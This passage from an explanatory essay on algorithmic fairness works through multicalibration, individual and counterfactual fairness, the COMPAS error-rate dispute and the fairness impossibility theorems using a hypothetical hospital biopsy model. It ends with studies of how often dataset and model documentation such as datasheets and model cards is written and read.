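|P(Y = 1 | R = r, person in S) − r| ≤ α

Here α is a small permitted error. Suppose 100 of the 200 flagged patients in group B are under 50, and 90 of these younger patients have the disease, compared with 50 of the 100 older ones. The score of 0.7 is correct for the 200 patients as a whole, but too low for the younger ones and too high for the older ones. If the collection includes each age group within group B, multicalibration requires scores close to 0.9 for the younger patients and 0.5 for the older ones.

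The collection might include every subgroup defined by a combination of four recorded features, which need not include race or sex. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues showed that an existing model can be made multicalibrated without losing accuracy. But the guarantee covers only subgroups that are large enough and identifiable from the recorded features. If the hospital did not record a trait that distinguished the patients it was missing, multicalibration would not protect them. Searching a large collection for badly scored subgroups can also take too much computing time.

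### Individual fairness

All the criteria so far concern averages over groups. Dwork and colleagues instead required similar individuals to receive similar treatment. *The Fairness Field Guide* connects this to Aristotle's idea of "justice as consistency" (2022). The formula is:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

M(x) gives the probabilities of the possible decisions about person x, and D measures how far apart two people's probabilities are. The distance d measures how different the two people are for the purpose at hand, on a scale from 0 to 1. D must be no greater than d. When there are only two possible decisions, D can be the difference between the two people's chances of receiving one of them. If d is 0.1 for two patients and one has a 60% chance of being sent for a biopsy, the other's chance must be between 50% and 70%.

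A simple threshold can violate this rule, because two almost identical patients on either side of it get opposite decisions. Dwork and colleagues therefore allow some randomness in the decisions. The table for the two groups contains only totals, so it can't show whether the hospital's model satisfies individual fairness.

Individual fairness permits unequal flagging rates when the groups really differ. Suppose the hospital treats all sick patients as identical and all healthy patients as identical, and sets the distance between a sick patient and a healthy one at 1. It could then flag every sick patient and no healthy ones, which would give the two groups flagging rates of 50% and 20%. Dwork and colleagues proved a general result which implies that this 30-percentage-point gap is the largest possible in this case.

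The difficulty is choosing the distance d. Dwork and colleagues call justifying it one of the most challenging parts of their approach. They suggest that a regulator or civil rights organization might propose it, and they want it to be public and open to revision. But people who disagree about whether an applicant from a poor school with good grades is similar to one from a rich school with excellent grades will also disagree about the distance between them, and the formula cannot settle this because it only enforces the distance they choose.

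### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner and colleagues call a decision fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. For a patient in group A with features x, this means that for each possible decision y:

P(Ŷ(G←A) = y | X = x, G = A) = P(Ŷ(G←B) = y | X = x, G = A)

The arrow means setting the patient's group in a causal model, a set of equations describing what causes what. Changing the entry for "group" in the patient's record is not enough, because membership may also have affected the patient's income, address or test results. The hospital first uses the patient's record to estimate background factors that group membership did not cause. It then changes the group in the causal model and recalculates everything that depends on the group. Finally, it runs the biopsy model on the altered record and compares the result with the original one.

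One way to satisfy counterfactual fairness is to use only information that group membership does not affect, but this can exclude relevant facts. If the disease is more common in group A because discrimination has led its members to live near a polluting factory, then the extra risk is an effect of group membership. A counterfactually fair model could not generally use that risk to decide who needs a biopsy, so even a perfectly accurate model could fail the criterion. This seems a poor result in medicine, though it is easier to defend in lending, where using such information could penalize people for the effects of past discrimination. Some later versions of the criterion allow certain effects of group membership and exclude others.

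The calculation also depends on a causal model that someone has to choose, and Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that specifying its equations is a strong assumption. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) raises the more basic problem of deciding which imaginary worlds to consider and how closely they should resemble the real one. It is unclear, for example, what a particular woman's medical history would have been if she had been born a man.

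Researchers also disagree about how much counterfactual fairness adds to demographic parity. A model that uses only background factors statistically independent of group membership will flag both groups at the same rate, which is demographic parity. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) argues that the two criteria are essentially equivalent, but *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) rejects that conclusion.

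### Roots in employment and education tests

Several of these criteria are much older than machine learning. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces them to the years after the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, when psychologists began to ask whether tests for jobs and college admission were discriminatory. T. Anne Cleary called a test biased if its predictions were consistently too high or too low for some group. Thorndike, another psychologist, proposed that the ratio of people selected to people who would succeed should be the same in each group. The hospital's model would pass the equivalent test because, in each group, it flags as many patients as have the disease.

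In 1971, Darlington described a version of demographic parity. Cole proposed equal true positive rates in 1973, and Linn described equal positive predictive values the same year without endorsing them. Petersen and Novick considered what is now called equalized odds in 1976. Research on such definitions then largely stopped, partly because nobody could settle which one to use. In 2001, Cole called the results "ultimately disappointing".

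Thorndike also noticed that the earlier work assumed an unbiased measure of success. Cleary's study compared scores on the SAT, a college admission test, with students' later grades at three colleges, and found little evidence that the test was biased. Larger studies later found that the SAT predicted higher grades for Black students than they received. This would suggest a bias in their favour if the grades were fair, but Hutchinson and Mitchell note that the grades may have been more biased than the test.

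### When the labels are wrong

The same problem affects the hospital if its label is a recorded diagnosis. Suppose doctors diagnosed everyone in group A correctly but missed the disease in 100 patients in group B. Group B then has 300 sick patients, of whom only 200 are recorded as sick. The model flagged 20 of the 100 missed patients, and these 20 are wrongly counted as false positives. It did not flag the other 80.

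| | Group A | Group B, according to the records | Group B, in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging rate | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| True positive rate | 70% | 70% | 53% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 7.5% | 5.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 70% | 70% | 80% |
| Share of unflagged patients who are sick | 30% | 7.5% | 17.5% |

The model appears to satisfy equal opportunity, but it finds only 160 of the 300 sick patients in group B. The gap in false positive rates is slightly wider than measured, so the measured violation of equalized odds is also wrong. Predictive parity fails too, since flagged patients are more often sick in group B. The scores are no longer calibrated, because 80% of the group B patients with a score of 0.7 are sick, as are 17.5% of those with a score of 0.075.

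Demographic parity does not use the label, so the flagging rates are still correct. That is a reason to consider demographic parity when the labels are untrustworthy. But equalizing the rates would not ensure that the hospital flagged the right people. If it used the same model to choose more patients from group B, it would tend to pick those who resembled patients doctors had already diagnosed.

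Multicalibration would match the scores to the faulty diagnoses in more and smaller subgroups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues say that they address bias introduced during learning, not bias already in the data. Individual fairness can avoid the problem if the distance between patients comes from a reliable source, but a distance based on past diagnoses would treat an undiagnosed patient as similar to a healthy one.

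Kusner and colleagues designed counterfactual fairness partly for cases where the training labels are biased. In one of their examples, a city predicts crime from arrest records. They argue that equal opportunity can't correct for uneven policing and that a causal model should represent the uneven policing. This could work if the causal model is right, but whoever builds it has to know how the labels became biased.

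To find the missing diagnoses, the hospital would need evidence from outside its records, such as biopsies of some patients the model had not flagged. Hardt and colleagues likewise advise developers to examine closely how they define and measure the outcome before relying on the paper's criteria.

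## Why the definitions conflict

The hospital's model was equally good at finding sick patients in both groups, and its flags were equally reliable, but it flagged healthy patients four times as often in group A. COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, produced a similar pattern in a real court system. In 2016 its critics and its vendor judged it by different criteria and reached opposite conclusions. Researchers soon proved that an imperfect tool could not fully satisfy both criteria, because the two groups of defendants had different base rates.

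### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS scores defendants from 1 to 10, based partly on their answers to a questionnaire. Northpointe, the company that sold it, labelled scores of 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". Broward County, Florida, used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, its reporters obtained the scores of everyone assessed there in 2013 and 2014 and matched them to later criminal records. They treated a medium or high score as a flag, and a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

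| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (reoffended) | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| False positive rate | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| True positive rate | 1,369 of 1,901 (72%) | 505 of 966 (52%) |
| Positive predictive value | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

ProPublica focused on COMPAS's errors. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged. Among those who did reoffend, COMPAS had rated 48% of white defendants low-risk, compared with 28% of Black defendants.

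Northpointe replied that ProPublica had neglected the difference in base rates, and that the proper test was whether a flag was equally reliable for both races. COMPAS does well on that test, since 63% of flagged Black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants reoffended. Northpointe also objected to counting medium scores as flags. But ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* reports that the disparity grew when only high scores counted. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were then three times as likely as white defendants to be flagged.

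In another reply, ProPublica wrongly concluded that white defendants with higher scores were more likely to reoffend than Black defendants with higher scores. Its own table shows the reverse. ProPublica had divided the true positive rate by the false positive rate, which gave 1.6 for Black defendants and 2.2 for white defendants. That ratio measures how much a higher score should raise an estimate of someone's risk, and the estimate for Black defendants started from a higher base rate.

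*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found an error in ProPublica's data. Among people scored too recently for a two-year follow-up, ProPublica had kept those who had been arrested again and dropped those who had not. This made the base rates and positive predictive values too high. It did not affect the false positive rates, which cover only people who did not reoffend, so the disparity that ProPublica emphasized remains after the correction.

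### An identity that links the criteria

Both sides had calculated their main figures correctly. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained how by deriving an equation that ties the figures together. Take a group of N people with base rate p. The outcome is true for pN of them, and the system flags a share of these equal to the true positive rate (TPR), so:

true positives = TPR × pN

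If PPV is the positive predictive value, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one:

false positives = [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR × pN

The false positive rate (FPR) divides this by the (1 − p)N people for whom the outcome is false. N cancels out, leaving:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

If two groups have the same positive predictive value and the same true positive rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the system produces no false positives or no true positives. This follows from arithmetic, so it holds for any system that flags people.

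In the hospital, the last two terms are the same for both groups. The first is 0.5/0.5 = 1 for group A and 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for group B, which accounts for the whole fourfold gap in false positive rates. Suppose the hospital raised group B's false positive rate to 30% to match group A's, and still found 140 of the group's 200 sick patients. It would send 240 healthy patients in group B for biopsies instead of 60. Only 140 of the group's 380 flags would be correct, so the positive predictive value would fall from 70% to about 37%. This is levelling down, because 180 more healthy people would have a biopsy and nobody in group A would benefit.

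The hospital could instead cut group A's false positive rate to 7.5%. To keep 70% of its flags correct, it would have to flag far fewer people and would find only about 88 of the group's 500 sick patients, down from 350.

In the COMPAS data, base rates, true positive rates and positive predictive values all differed between Black and white defendants. The false positive rate was 1.9 times as high for Black defendants. That ratio is the product of 1.63 from the difference in base rates, 1.38 from the higher true positive rate for Black defendants, and 0.85 from their slightly higher positive predictive value. Northpointe was therefore right that base rates mattered, but they accounted for only part of the disparity. Chouldechova calculated that, with equal positive predictive values, COMPAS would have had to miss about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended, instead of 28%, to bring the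 Black false positive rate down to the white one.

### The same conflict in scores

A court might hope to avoid the problem by giving judges the scores without any threshold. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, showed that the conflict would remain. They considered three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated in each group, in the strict sense that a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance.
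- People who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
- People who do not have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

They proved that scores can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect, meaning that the available facts determine every outcome.

The proof is short. Let y be the average score of people who have the outcome and x the average score of people who do not. If the scores are calibrated, they add up to the number of people in the group who have the outcome. Dividing by the size of the group gives:

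(1 − p)x + py = p

For group A in the hospital, where p is 0.5, this simplifies to x = 1 − y. For group B, where p is 0.2, it simplifies to x = (1 − y)/4. The last two conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups, so the only solution is y = 1 and x = 0. Every sick patient then has a score of 1 and every healthy patient a score of 0, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and have many solutions.

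The calibrated scores in the hospital example illustrate the conflict. Sick patients have fairly close average scores, 0.58 in group A and 0.51 in group B, but healthy patients average 0.42 in group A and only 0.12 in group B.

Kleinberg and colleagues point out that the proof applies equally to risk estimates made by people and by computers, so a court that replaced COMPAS with judges' own estimates would face the same conflict.

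### What the proofs leave open

These results rule out exact equality on every criterion at once. They do not imply that narrowing one gap must widen another. Suppose an earlier version of the hospital's model had learned from too few patients in group B. It found only 100 of the group's 200 sick patients and wrongly flagged 320 of the 800 healthy ones. More data from group B then lets it find 140 sick patients and wrongly flag only 200 healthy ones. (These numbers are invented too.)

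| | Group A | Group B before | Group B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 70% | 50% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% | 25% |
| Positive predictive value | 70% | 24% | 41% |

All three gaps shrink, and no patient group does worse. Trade-offs become unavoidable only once a system is about as good as the data allow, and a system trained on data that under-represent some groups may be far from that point.

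The criteria can also be met approximately. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that scores can nearly meet all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect, but "nearly" can allow sizable gaps. In *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023), Bell, Bynum and colleagues let the groups' false positive rates, false negative rates and positive predictive values each differ by a few percentage points. With a tolerance of five points, they found many workable combinations for base rates up to 10 points apart, and in some cases up to 20.

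The base rates for Black and white defendants in Broward County were 12 points apart. Suppose the results for white defendants stayed the same, but COMPAS flagged fewer Black defendants, so that it found 47.5% of those who reoffended and 64% of its flags were correct. By Chouldechova's identity, the Black false positive rate would be about 28%. The two groups would then differ by less than five points on each of these three measures. COMPAS would miss more than half of the Black defendants who reoffended, although it already missed nearly half of the white ones. Its scores may not be accurate enough to produce these figures.

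Bell and colleagues also looked for fair selections in five real datasets, including Ukrainian exam results, Taiwanese loans and American census data. They had a program search for a list of people that met all three tolerances while 30% of the choices were wrong. It found at least one workable list length for 29 of the 32 combinations of outcome and protected attribute. One of the three failures involved a German exam with base rates of 27% among rural students and 9% among urban ones.

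This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the program could see everyone's actual outcome when it chose the list. A real model has to work from the features, and Bell and colleagues leave open how to find a fair model. A five-point tolerance is also lenient when the rates are low. False positive rates of 1% and 6% would pass, although one is six times the other. That leniency may partly explain why short lists did well in the experiments, since a system that flags few people can't have a high false positive rate in any group. Bell and colleagues credit the greater accuracy of short lists.

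Even checking whether a gap is within a tolerance can be difficult when groups are small. Ferrara proposes calculating the smallest gap that an audit could detect in a group of a given size. If that gap is 15 points, a measured gap of four points is poor evidence that the real gap is below five.

### Whether unequal error rates are unfair

Approximately satisfying the fairness criteria matters less if some of them are poor measures of fairness. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that equal error rates are a poor measure. They regard the impossibility theorems mainly as proof that several flawed criteria are incompatible.

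Some researchers prefer to estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply one threshold to everyone. Suppose that detaining a defendant does harm c and preventing a crime does good b. Detaining someone whose chance of committing a crime is r does more good than harm if r × b is greater than c, so the threshold should be c/b, whatever the defendant's race. If preventing a crime is worth twice the harm of a detention, courts should detain people whose risk is above 50%. To equalize false positive rates, a court would generally need different thresholds for different groups, and would detain some people while releasing others who were more dangerous.

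A single threshold produces unequal error rates whenever risk is distributed differently in the two groups. The philosopher Brian Hedden (2021) used coins to make a related point in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*. Suppose that each of 200 people holds a coin, and a forecaster who knows each coin's exact bias predicts heads when heads is more likely than not. (The numbers here are invented.)

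| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 50 land heads 90% of the time, 50 land heads 10% of the time | 50 land heads 60% of the time, 50 land heads 40% of the time |
| Expected heads | 50 | 50 |
| Correct predictions of heads | 45 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| False positive rate | 5 of 50 (10%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |

The forecaster has treated everyone identically and used all the available information. Even so, the false positive rate is four times as high in room B as in room A, and the positive predictive value is 90% in room A and 60% in room B. The impossibility theorems don't explain these differences, because the base rates are equal. Hedden concluded that, of the standard statistical criteria, only calibration within groups could be a requirement of fairness.

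Calibration is not enough for fairness. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that wants to avoid lending to minority applicants. It ignores income and credit history and scores applicants only by neighbourhood. If people of both races default at similar rates within each neighbourhood, the scores are calibrated, but the bank can use them to refuse reliable minority borrowers who live in neighbourhoods where defaults are common. Developers can produce the same result unintentionally by leaving out an informative feature.

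In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, the legal scholar Deborah Hellman (2020) defended the use of error rates to assess fairness. She argues that equal predictive value concerns what a judge should believe about a defendant, whereas fairness usually concerns what the judge does. She focuses on the ratio of false positives to false negatives, which reflects how a system balances the two kinds of mistake. Among Black defendants, COMPAS wrongly flagged about six people for every four reoffenders it missed, compared with about three for every four among white defendants. Hellman thinks unequal ratios are a good reason to suspect unfairness, though she does not regard them as unfair in themselves.

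Unequal error rates also lead to unequal treatment if decisions follow the flags. Chouldechova considered a rule that gives flagged defendants a longer sentence. Among people who do not reoffend, the average racial difference in sentence length equals the extra time multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With ProPublica's figures and an extra year for each flag, Black defendants who did not reoffend would serve about two and a half months longer on average than white ones.

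The coin example also differs from a courtroom because Hedden's forecaster knows the true odds and a court never does. In Broward County, women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended less than 50% of the time, while men with the same score reoffended more than 60% of the time. Corbett-Davies and Goel use this to argue that a risk score should take sex into account. It also shows that the same score threshold meant a different level of risk for women than for men.

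The labels are a harder problem, because ProPublica's data record arrests, not crimes. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes. If police catch offenders of one race more often, the base rates, error rates and apparent calibration could all be misleading. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that there is no easy solution, but suggest predicting arrests for violent crime, which researchers believe are less biased than arrests for minor offences. Their case for a single threshold is persuasive when the labels are reliable and the features are informative. When either is in doubt, a gap in error rates is worth investigating, as Hellman says.

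### Changing the decision or the conditions behind it

All these positions take the decision itself for granted. Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, argues that the dilemma is so painful because an oppressed group has a higher rate of whatever the system predicts, and because the authorities respond to a high score by punishing people or refusing them a benefit. Both conditions lie outside the algorithm, and reformers could change either one.

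One approach is to reduce the difference in base rates, because the definitions would no longer conflict mathematically if the rates became equal. Green cites evidence that better access to education, welfare and affordable housing reduces crime, and proposes decriminalizing conduct that legislators made criminal to subjugate minorities.

The other option is to reduce the harm a high risk score causes. Several US jurisdictions stopped seeking pretrial detention for people arrested for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies, and saw no increase in reoffending. Others offer high-risk defendants support instead of jail. Under the support policy, a false positive leads to unneeded help, which is much less harmful than unneeded detention.

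Green's argument does not refute the theorems, since the identity would still hold for a tool that assigned social workers, but the conflict would matter less. Green's approach seems the most useful response where a government is free to alter the penalty. However, social conditions change slowly, and courts have to decide cases in the meantime. Support is also often scarce, and rationing it again raises the question of whom the system overlooks, as the health-care audit showed. A public body that has to select people, as Amsterdam did when checking welfare applications, still needs a fairness criterion.

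### Fairness and accuracy

The conflict between fairness criteria is separate from the question of whether they make a system less accurate. If developers have already found the most accurate possible rule for a dataset, adding a fairness requirement can only reduce measured accuracy or leave it unchanged, so the practical question is how large any loss is.

The loss from imposing a fairness criterion depends on the criterion and the task. In the lending simulation by Hardt and colleagues, equalized odds cost the lender far more than equal opportunity did. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2021) found much smaller losses in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*. According to Bell and colleagues, Rodolfa's team studied four public-policy problems and found models that were fair in their false negative rates with no loss of positive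 predictive value.

Rodolfa and colleagues suggested limited resources as the explanation. Public agencies often choose a fixed number of people from the top of a ranking, and those just above and just below the cut-off tend to have similar scores. Suppose an agency with 100 places removes five people who each have a 48% chance of needing help and adds five from another group who each have a 46% chance. On average, it would select only 0.1 fewer people who need help. The loss would be larger if the agency had to reach much further down the list or equalize several error rates at once. The four cases show that a serious trade-off is not inevitable, but they don't establish how common one is.

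Sometimes fairness and accuracy improve together. Corbett-Davies and Goel calculate that accounting for sex could allow Broward County to detain fewer people, particularly women, with the same benefit to public safety. If the labels are biased, like the hospital's incomplete diagnoses in group B, a drop in measured accuracy may not mean the predictions are worse.

### When meeting a criterion harms the group

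Accuracy and error rates describe decisions at the time they are made. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) models what happens to borrowers afterwards. In the model, credit scores rise when borrowers repay a loan and fall when they default. The paper examines whether a fairness criterion raises or lowers the disadvantaged group's average score.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that repaying a loan adds 50 points to a borrower's credit score and defaulting subtracts 100. A loan then raises a borrower's expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two thirds. A bank that lends only to people with at least an 80% chance of repaying approves 100 applicants from the disadvantaged group, each with a 90% chance. They gain 35 points each on average, or 3,500 in total.

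Suppose demographic parity requires the bank to approve 200 more people from the group. If each has a 75% chance of repaying, they gain 12.5 points on average. The group benefits, although the bank takes risks it would otherwise have avoided. But if each has only a 50% chance, they lose 25 points on average, or 5,000 in total. The group then has a net loss of 1,500 points, which leaves it worse off than if the bank had ignored the criterion or lent to no one in the group.

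Liu and colleagues proved that demographic parity and equal opportunity can each raise, lower or leave unchanged the disadvantaged group's credit scores, depending on how scores are distributed in the two groups. They also found that the criteria help in a wider range of cases when the bank underestimates the disadvantaged group's creditworthiness, because some of the people it would otherwise refuse are good borrowers. The model covers only one round of lending and measures well-being by credit scores alone, so it can't predict the effect of a real lending policy. It shows that a bank can't assume that approving more people will help them unless it knows how loans affect the people who receive them.

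## Dataset documentation: what it asks for and whether it is done

To apply any fairness criterion sensibly, developers need to know who is in their data and what the labels measure. They often know neither, because they train models on datasets that other people made. The best-known remedy is the datasheet, a structured document in which a dataset's makers record why and how they created it, what it contains and how others should use it.

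Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, took the idea from electronics, where manufacturers supply every component with a datasheet giving its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Engineers need this information because real components, such as capacitors, depart from their idealized equations in different ways, and whether a departure matters depends on the circuit. Similarly, a collection of photographs might be good enough for training software to sort holiday pictures but not to identify suspects.

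### The questions in a datasheet

Gebru and colleagues wrote roughly 50 questions, grouped by stage in the life of a dataset. A dataset's makers should read them all before collecting any data, then answer each group when they reach that stage. The table gives shortened versions of some questions, with answers for an imaginary dataset of 20,000 faces.

| Stage | Sample question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
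| Motivation | Why did you create the dataset, and who paid for it? | To train software that checks whether a selfie matches the photograph on an identity card. Our company paid. |
| Composition | Which groups does it identify, and how large are they? | Men are 70% of the people, lighter-skinned people 85% and darker-skinned women 3%. |
| Collection | How did you get the data, and did the people consent? | A program downloaded the pictures from news websites. We did not ask the people in them. |
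| Processing | How did you clean and label the data? | Software discarded pictures in which it found no face. Contractors judged sex and skin type by eye. |
| Uses | Could anything about the data lead to unfair treatment? | Software trained on it may make more errors on darker-skinned women. Do not use it for policing. |
| Distribution | Who can have the dataset, and on what terms? | University researchers, for non-commercial work. |
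| Maintenance | Who will correct errors? | One engineer until the end of next year, and nobody after that. |

A developer would learn about under-representation from the answer on composition. The answer on processing points to a less obvious risk, because face-detection software that often misses darker-skinned people would have removed some of them from the dataset before anyone counted how many people of each group it contained.

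A datasheet can also help a reader spot a badly chosen label, because one of its questions is what label comes with each example. For the health-care score that favoured white patients, an honest answer would have been "the patient's cost in the following year". The reader would still have had to realize that cost is a poor measure of medical need.

The researchers revised the questions over about a year, partly by testing them with product teams at two large American technology companies. The teams tended to avoid legal and ethical questions when these had their own section, so the researchers moved them to the sections on the stages where the issues arise. On lawyers' advice, they also stopped asking whether a dataset complied with regulations and asked for relevant facts instead.

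Gebru and colleagues don't present datasheets as a complete solution. Makers can't foresee every use of their data, and they may have no record of people's race or sex. Writing a datasheet takes time and can expose a company to legal risk. A datasheet also doesn't prove that the dataset contains what its makers describe.

### Related formats

Other researchers adapted the idea for particular kinds of data or readers. Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements for language datasets. These add details about the people who labelled the text, such as their native language, which could affect whether they understand a joke or consider a message rude. Sarah Holland and colleagues proposed the dataset nutrition label, which is shorter than a datasheet, and hoped that developers would use it to check for problems while building a model.

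Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson (2022), in *Data Cards*, designed a summary of 31 aspects of a dataset for use at Google. Each row becomes more detailed from left to right, so that a manager and an engineer can use the same page. Margaret Mitchell, Gebru and colleagues proposed model cards, which describe a trained model's intended uses and its performance, including performance by group. If the vendors in the Gender Shades audit had published accurate model cards, their customers could have seen the gaps in error rates without waiting for an outside audit.

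All of these are mainly for people to read. Croissant, from 2024, is a standard format that software can read, so a website could use it to find every dataset with a certain licence or collection method. *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) counts 30 fields in the current version of Croissant. Ten hold basic facts such as the dataset's name and creator, and 20 cover "responsible AI" topics such as the data's collection method and limitations.

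### How a document could prevent harm

Suppose a bank wants to use the imaginary face dataset to check customers' identities. An engineer reads the datasheet, notices that only 3% of the people in it are darker-skinned women, and persuades the bank to collect more photographs of them before launch. The software then locks fewer darker-skinned women out of their accounts.

This works only if the makers write the datasheet, the engineer reads it and sees the problem, the bank agrees to change its plan, and the new photographs improve the software. Fewer steps are needed if the makers notice the imbalance while answering the datasheet's questions and correct it before anyone else uses the data.

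*Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024) reviews 37 proposed formats and 22 empirical studies, and describes these routes and others. Documents may also help different teams in a company understand one another, or give auditors evidence they couldn't get from the system alone. The available studies test some of these steps much better than others.

### Whether people write the documents

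Most of the surveys concern Hugging Face, a website where developers share datasets and models. It gives people who upload a dataset a template for a "dataset card", which includes some of the same information as a datasheet. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) examined all 24,065 datasets on the site in March 2023. Only 7,433 (30.9%) had a card with any content, and another 6,578 had an empty card.

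Datasets that were downloaded more were much better documented. Datasets with a non-empty card accounted for 95.0% of all downloads. Among the cards for the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86.0% had something in all five recommended sections, compared with 7.9% of cards for datasets with no downloads. Good cards may attract users, but well-funded teams may also be more likely to produce both popular datasets and full cards.

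Yang and colleagues used a program that checked for text under each section title, so a single vague sentence would have been enough for a section to count as filled in. In the top 100 cards, 69.8% of the text described the dataset and its structure, while the section on social impact, bias and other limitations made up 2.1%. Someone downloading a popular dataset could therefore expect to find a card, but little in it about who might be harmed.

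Model cards have similar gaps. *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) found that developers on Hugging Face filled in the training section most consistently and most often neglected the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation. According to Winecoff and Bogen, fewer than 30% of public model cards contain evaluation results. The rest therefore can't show performance by group, which was one of the main reasons for having model cards. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) found that ethical considerations were the least common topic in 378 model cards and 321 dataset cards from 2022.

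A more recent audit, *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025), checked 100 popular datasets from Hugging Face and three other repositories. Their makers usually explained how to use the data but gave very little information about how it was created or who would maintain it. These omissions are serious for anyone concerned about bias, because sampling and labelling errors arise when people create the data.

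In *TEDI*, Hutiri, Cimpoi and colleagues (2025) applied a list of 143 indicators to the documentation of 114 datasets containing human voices. Only a few datasets had documentation covering consent, privacy or harmful content. Makers who had recorded people directly or recruited them online were more likely to cover such topics than those who had copied material from the web. That is unsurprising, because a team that records volunteers has to deal with consent anyway, while one that downloads videos may never contact the people in them.

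In 2026, Arda and colleagues looked in 602 papers about datasets, most of them popular ones, for the information in the 30 Croissant fields. On average, the papers covered 19.2 fields (64%). More than 90% of papers discussed limitations and intended uses, but fewer than 25% gave the period of collection or explained what was missing from the data. A language model extracted the information, and people checked its work for only 102 of the papers.

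It is hard to tell from these audits whether documentation has improved since 2023. The 2026 figures look better, but they come from research papers, which have to satisfy reviewers, while most dataset cards do not. Counting papers that mention limitations also differs from measuring how much of a card discusses them. Both the 2025 and the 2026 audits found poor coverage of how people collected the data, so that weakness has probably persisted.

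Arda and colleagues report that Hugging Face now hosts more than 500,000 public datasets, over 20 times as many as in the 2023 survey. Even if the typical dataset card has improved, there may be far more undocumented datasets than before.

### Whether writing them changes the makers' work

Gebru and colleagues think a dataset's makers benefit mainly from the careful reflection needed to answer the questions. Pushkarna and colleagues saw some signs of this when they worked with 12 teams to create 22 data cards. Makers began to consider why so many values in a dataset were unknown, and saw a need to agree on the meaning of the terms they used for labelling. The researchers describe these as opportunities for future improvement, so it isn't clear whether anyone corrected the data. They were also testing their own design, with no comparison group.

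Heger, Marquis and colleagues (2022) obtained less encouraging results in *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*. They interviewed 14 machine learning practitioners at one large technology company and had them answer questions from the datasheet. The participants did not connect the questions with their ethical purposes, and they often struggled to provide the information that someone new to the dataset would need. Their usual documentation was improvised and short-sighted. They wanted documentation to fit their existing tools and be automated as much as possible.

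Fourteen people from one company can't represent the industry, but the findings are credible partly because two of the researchers, Hanna Wallach and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan, had helped write the original datasheet proposal and had little reason to make it look bad.

Winecoff and Bogen found similar problems across several workplace studies. Companies rarely made documentation a priority unless a regulator or client required it, and employees thought building products would do more to get them promoted. Under time pressure, some left questions blank or copied answers from documents about other systems. The people writing the documentation were often not the ones who would benefit from it, which helps explain why they took these shortcuts.

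### Whether readers notice problems and act

Boyd's doctoral dissertation, *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (2020), contains the most direct test of how a datasheet affects readers. The experiment appeared as a separate paper in 2021.

Boyd recruited 23 people who worked with machine learning or were studying it. Each read a request from an imaginary chain of jewellery shops that wanted to detect faces in its security video, and later to recognize repeat offenders and "suspicious behavior". Each also received 171 photographs, which Boyd had chosen so that 71% appeared to show men and 89% appeared to show white people.

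Boyd randomly assigned 11 of the participants to receive a datasheet as well. It included a warning that the pictures came from a website whose users were mostly white and male. The participants then had about 25 minutes to plan the project while thinking aloud. Afterwards, Boyd interviewed them, starting with general questions about their plans and ending with a direct question about ethical or legal issues. The table shows when each person first raised an ethical problem.

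| First mention of an ethical problem | With datasheet | Without datasheet |
|---|---|---|
| While working, with no prompt | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the question about ethics | 1 | 3 |
| After the question about ethics | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 12 |

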